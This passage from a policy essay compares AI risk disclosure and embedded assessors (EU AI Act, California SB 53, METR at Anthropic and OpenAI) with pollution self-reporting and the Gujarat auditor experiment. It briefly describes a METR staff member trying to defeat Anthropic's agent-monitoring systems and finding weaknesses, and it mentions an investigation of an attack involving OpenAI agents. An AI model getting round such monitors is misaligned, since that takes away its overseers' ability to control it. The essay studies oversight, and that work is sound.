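The EU gives its regulator the most detail. Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Before release, developers that sign the code send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, but they publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to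 be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it should cover many models that SB 53 misses.

Californians can therefore expect a public summary of a covered model's risks, but no official automatically receives the assessment behind it. In the EU, officials receive the full report, but the public may get nothing. It would be better for developers to publish the summary and send the regulator the full assessment, so that officials could check whether the summary was fair.

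### Assessors inside the companies

A regulator with the full report still depends on what the developer wrote. An embedded assessor works inside the company with access similar to an employee's and can examine its systems, read internal documents and question staff. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding assessors is the best way to study risks from models that companies use internally, which tests of a finished product often miss. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

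In March 2026, the research organisation METR carried out the first such assessment at an AI developer. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about and so couldn't have listed in its own risk report.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, and their report revealed much more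 about the agents than about the company.

The developer may also control what assessors publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Under SB 53, the developer explains its own redactions, and no outsider has to confirm that they were justified.

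Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and assessors would take serious unresolved problems to the board and eventually to a government body. They could also check the total computing power used to train a model, to settle whether SB 53 covers it.

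The arrangement's main weakness is that it is still voluntary. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't turn away its official examiners. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit several organisations. Either company could later change its mind or narrow the assessors' access.

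California may remove that choice. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a December proposal to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. But Congress could block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, so its disclosure requirements could be overridden too.

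## Industrial pollution: voluntary programmes, compulsory reporting and paid auditors

Most AI disclosure laws are too new to show whether voluntary promises, published reports or paid auditors reduce harm. Pollution control has a longer record, and researchers can compare the pollution a company reports with what it releases. The US chemical industry has both made voluntary promises and been required to publish reports, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors.

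### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In US polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

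The codes left companies a lot of freedom. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in its first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

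King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. They used emissions data for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Since large plants normally pollute more than small ones, they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

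Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their size and sector would suggest. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members on this measure, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left during those years. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't help members improve, but only weak evidence that it slowed their improvement.

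After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care and only about 2 points among members. The industry as a whole cut these emissions by nearly half over the period, and members could have cited that decline as proof that the programme worked. A report covering only members' reductions could have been accurate but misleading.

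King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike, so a heavy polluter that joined might face less pressure to improve. They mention that some socially responsible fund managers rewarded companies for adopting this kind of standard. Those investors may have been rewarding a promise from which they could learn little about a company's emissions.

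### A second study, and the addition of outside checks

A simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that join are the ones that find it hardest to cut pollution, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

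In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants like that one with similar plants outside the programme should show the effect of membership.

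On average, members' plants had 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent non-member plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no reduction among members and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations of air pollution relative to plant size. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. The results would also be misleading if Dow reacted to the pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, though the researchers also used a second set of reasons for joining that did not depend on a company's other plants.

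The programme may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found an improvement. This may be because an explosion is expensive and embarrassing for the company, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about voluntary pollution programmes in general, in which some researchers find them quite effective.

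The chemical industry later added outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry answered the criticism that year by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent third party. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and cites a federal report crediting King and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

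That claim needs support from data on members' performance after certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, comparing members with similar non-members before and after the change. But accidents are rare, and their number doesn't show whether routine pollution fell. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without independent certification, so their results don't show whether certification fixed this one.

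### The Toxics Release Inventory

Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a separate law made members and non-members alike disclose their emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory, which begins with figures for 1987. A plant with at least ten full-time employees must report its yearly releases of a listed chemical into air, water and soil if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical, or uses more than 10,000 pounds. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a review by Congress's audit office, put the list at 581 chemicals.

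The reporting law sets no limit on releases, so a plant can comply by truthfully reporting enormous ones. The journalist Cristine Russell found that the first reports showed large, "often staggering" amounts of toxic substances. Companies replied that their emissions were legal, and the argument shifted from whether they obeyed the law to whether the law was strict enough. Environmental critics said that the laws had too many loopholes and that many toxic chemicals released into the air were not specifically regulated.

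EPA also used the figures to negotiate 80 per cent cuts in toxic air emissions from the country's 40 worst plants, according to its *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available*. The agency's head cited the inventory when urging Congress to pass a stricter Clean Air Act.

Reported releases fell by 45.3 per cent nationally between 1988 and 1998, according to EPA, and by 79.5 per cent in Rhode Island. They have continued to fall in recent years, with air releases down 9 per cent from 2022 to 2023 (EPA (2025)). It's hard to say how much of this decline came from publishing the figures. Congress tightened the pollution laws during the same period, and Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry's improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production. No group of similar large plants kept its figures secret, so nobody can make the comparison that exposed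 Responsible Care.

### Were the reports true?

The inventory contains what plants say they released, and many figures are estimates. The US National Academies describe one method, in which a plant subtracts the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. If a plant buys 100,000 pounds and estimates that 98,000 went into its products, it reports 2,000 pounds. An error of 1 per cent in the product figure would change the reported release by almost half.

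de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the reports in two ways. They first compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The large drops that plants reported did not always match drops in the air. This doesn't prove that any particular plant lied, since a monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, including sources that don't have to report.

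The second check looked for signs of guesswork in the plants' reports. In many natural sets of figures, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share starting with digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 per cent start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent start with 9. People who make up figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. If many plants wrote down 500 or 5,000 pounds, for example, too many figures would start with 5. De Marchi and Hamilton found that the monitor readings had more small first digits, as expected, but that the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow Benford's law. Both chemicals were heavily regulated, which may have given plants more reason to distort their figures. The test can reveal suspicious numbers across an industry, but it can't show which plants were wrong or what they actually released.

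The reports still contain real information. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, linked releases in the inventory to shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights. Invented figures would be unlikely to show such a link. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, also found that reports of lead emissions became more accurate.

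According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, agency staff do some checks themselves, calling plants that report the largest releases, the biggest changes from the previous year, or suspiciously low figures for chemicals that evaporate easily. A plant that used the same slightly wrong estimate every year would probably not get a call.

These doubts also affect both Responsible Care studies, because they relied on the inventory. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. But a constant difference in care would not by itself explain why members improved more slowly.

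### Companies that report their own violations

The best evidence for self-reporting comes from companies that admit breaking the law. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA lowers the fine when a company finds a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported violations this way and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators scrutinised these companies less afterwards, and the results suggest that this was justified.

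In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution. The evidence was strong among facilities with clean records, but they found no such evidence among those with a history of problems. Voluntary reporting may therefore help a regulator identify companies that need less attention, but it is less useful for reforming the rest.

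A company that reports a specific leak gives the regulator something to check and faces a penalty if it doesn't fix the problem, whereas joining Responsible Care improved a company's reputation without requiring it to admit anything. Companies seem most willing to disclose a violation when they fear an inspector will find it anyway, and the violations they disclose tend to be fairly minor.

King and Lenox cite research crediting a nuclear industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice shared its assessment of an operator with the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Self-regulation in nuclear power worked with a government agency ready to punish operators that ignored the institute.

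### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollution in the plant's air and water emissions. Under the original scheme, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Under the scheme, auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors could make money only by skipping some measurements.

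Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, they randomly placed about half the plants in the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
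- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

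With a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented one reading at each of ten plants had about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked, assuming independent random draws.

The table compares the two groups near the end of the second year. The first two rows cover particulates, a form of air pollution with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. "Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit.

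| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but a remaining cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

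Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants had a large effect on the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

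The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits mainly affected the plants most likely to be penalised. The audit reports went to the regulator, and the improvement didn't depend on publishing them.

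The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But auditors reported higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, because auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent readings. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution causes.

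Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie, the non-profit that supported the study. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also provide for random assignment. However, the rules let companies commission audits, leave fees to later guidelines, and require auditors to keep project information strictly confidential. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. It also reports that almost half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so the boards may struggle to act on honest audits.

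### Which lessons apply to AI

New York's bias auditors and the EU's platform auditors have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, because they work for the companies they check or for those companies' vendors. X was able to replace the auditor that had criticised its risk assessment, which random assignment would have prevented. New York could assign bias auditors at random and pay them from a fund that employers pay into. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which would suit complex AI systems. Random assignment would make less difference for the most advanced models, because few organisations are qualified to assess them.

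Back-checks could also work where the law defines a figure precisely. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same applicant records. In the fraud-score example, an outside team could reopen a random 160 of the year's 800 investigations, the same 20 per cent as in Gujarat, and check whether the city had counted the innocent households correctly. The team would need a record of which software version produced each score, because a vendor can change its product between the audit and the back-check.

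Honest audits may change behaviour less in AI than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant. New York's bias audit law, for example, does not itself penalise a bad result.

The Responsible Care studies also needed data from companies that had not joined the programme. King and Lenox warn that research like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries, because few industries have to publish so much data. AI has the same problem. Outsiders can score how well companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House, but they have no comparable yearly figures on harm to set those companies against ones that made no promises.

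The largest difference is that inspectors can meter emissions. People can still interfere with the meters, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents evidence of strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors. Combining different chemicals into one total also requires judgement. King and Lenox weighted them by the EPA's thresholds for reporting spills, and those weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with another set of EPA toxicity weights. But people can agree on how many pounds of lead a plant released even if they disagree about how dangerous lead is.

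Many AI harms have no standard unit of measurement, as pollution does in pounds released. The city can count needless investigations and late payments, but it has no standard way to measure the fear that stops an eligible family from claiming, or to compare its severity with that of an eviction. The catastrophic risks covered by California's SB 53 are even harder to measure, because the harm may never have happened. An outside assessor can repeat a developer's tests but has no equivalent of an air monitor to check whether the developer's estimate of the risk was right.
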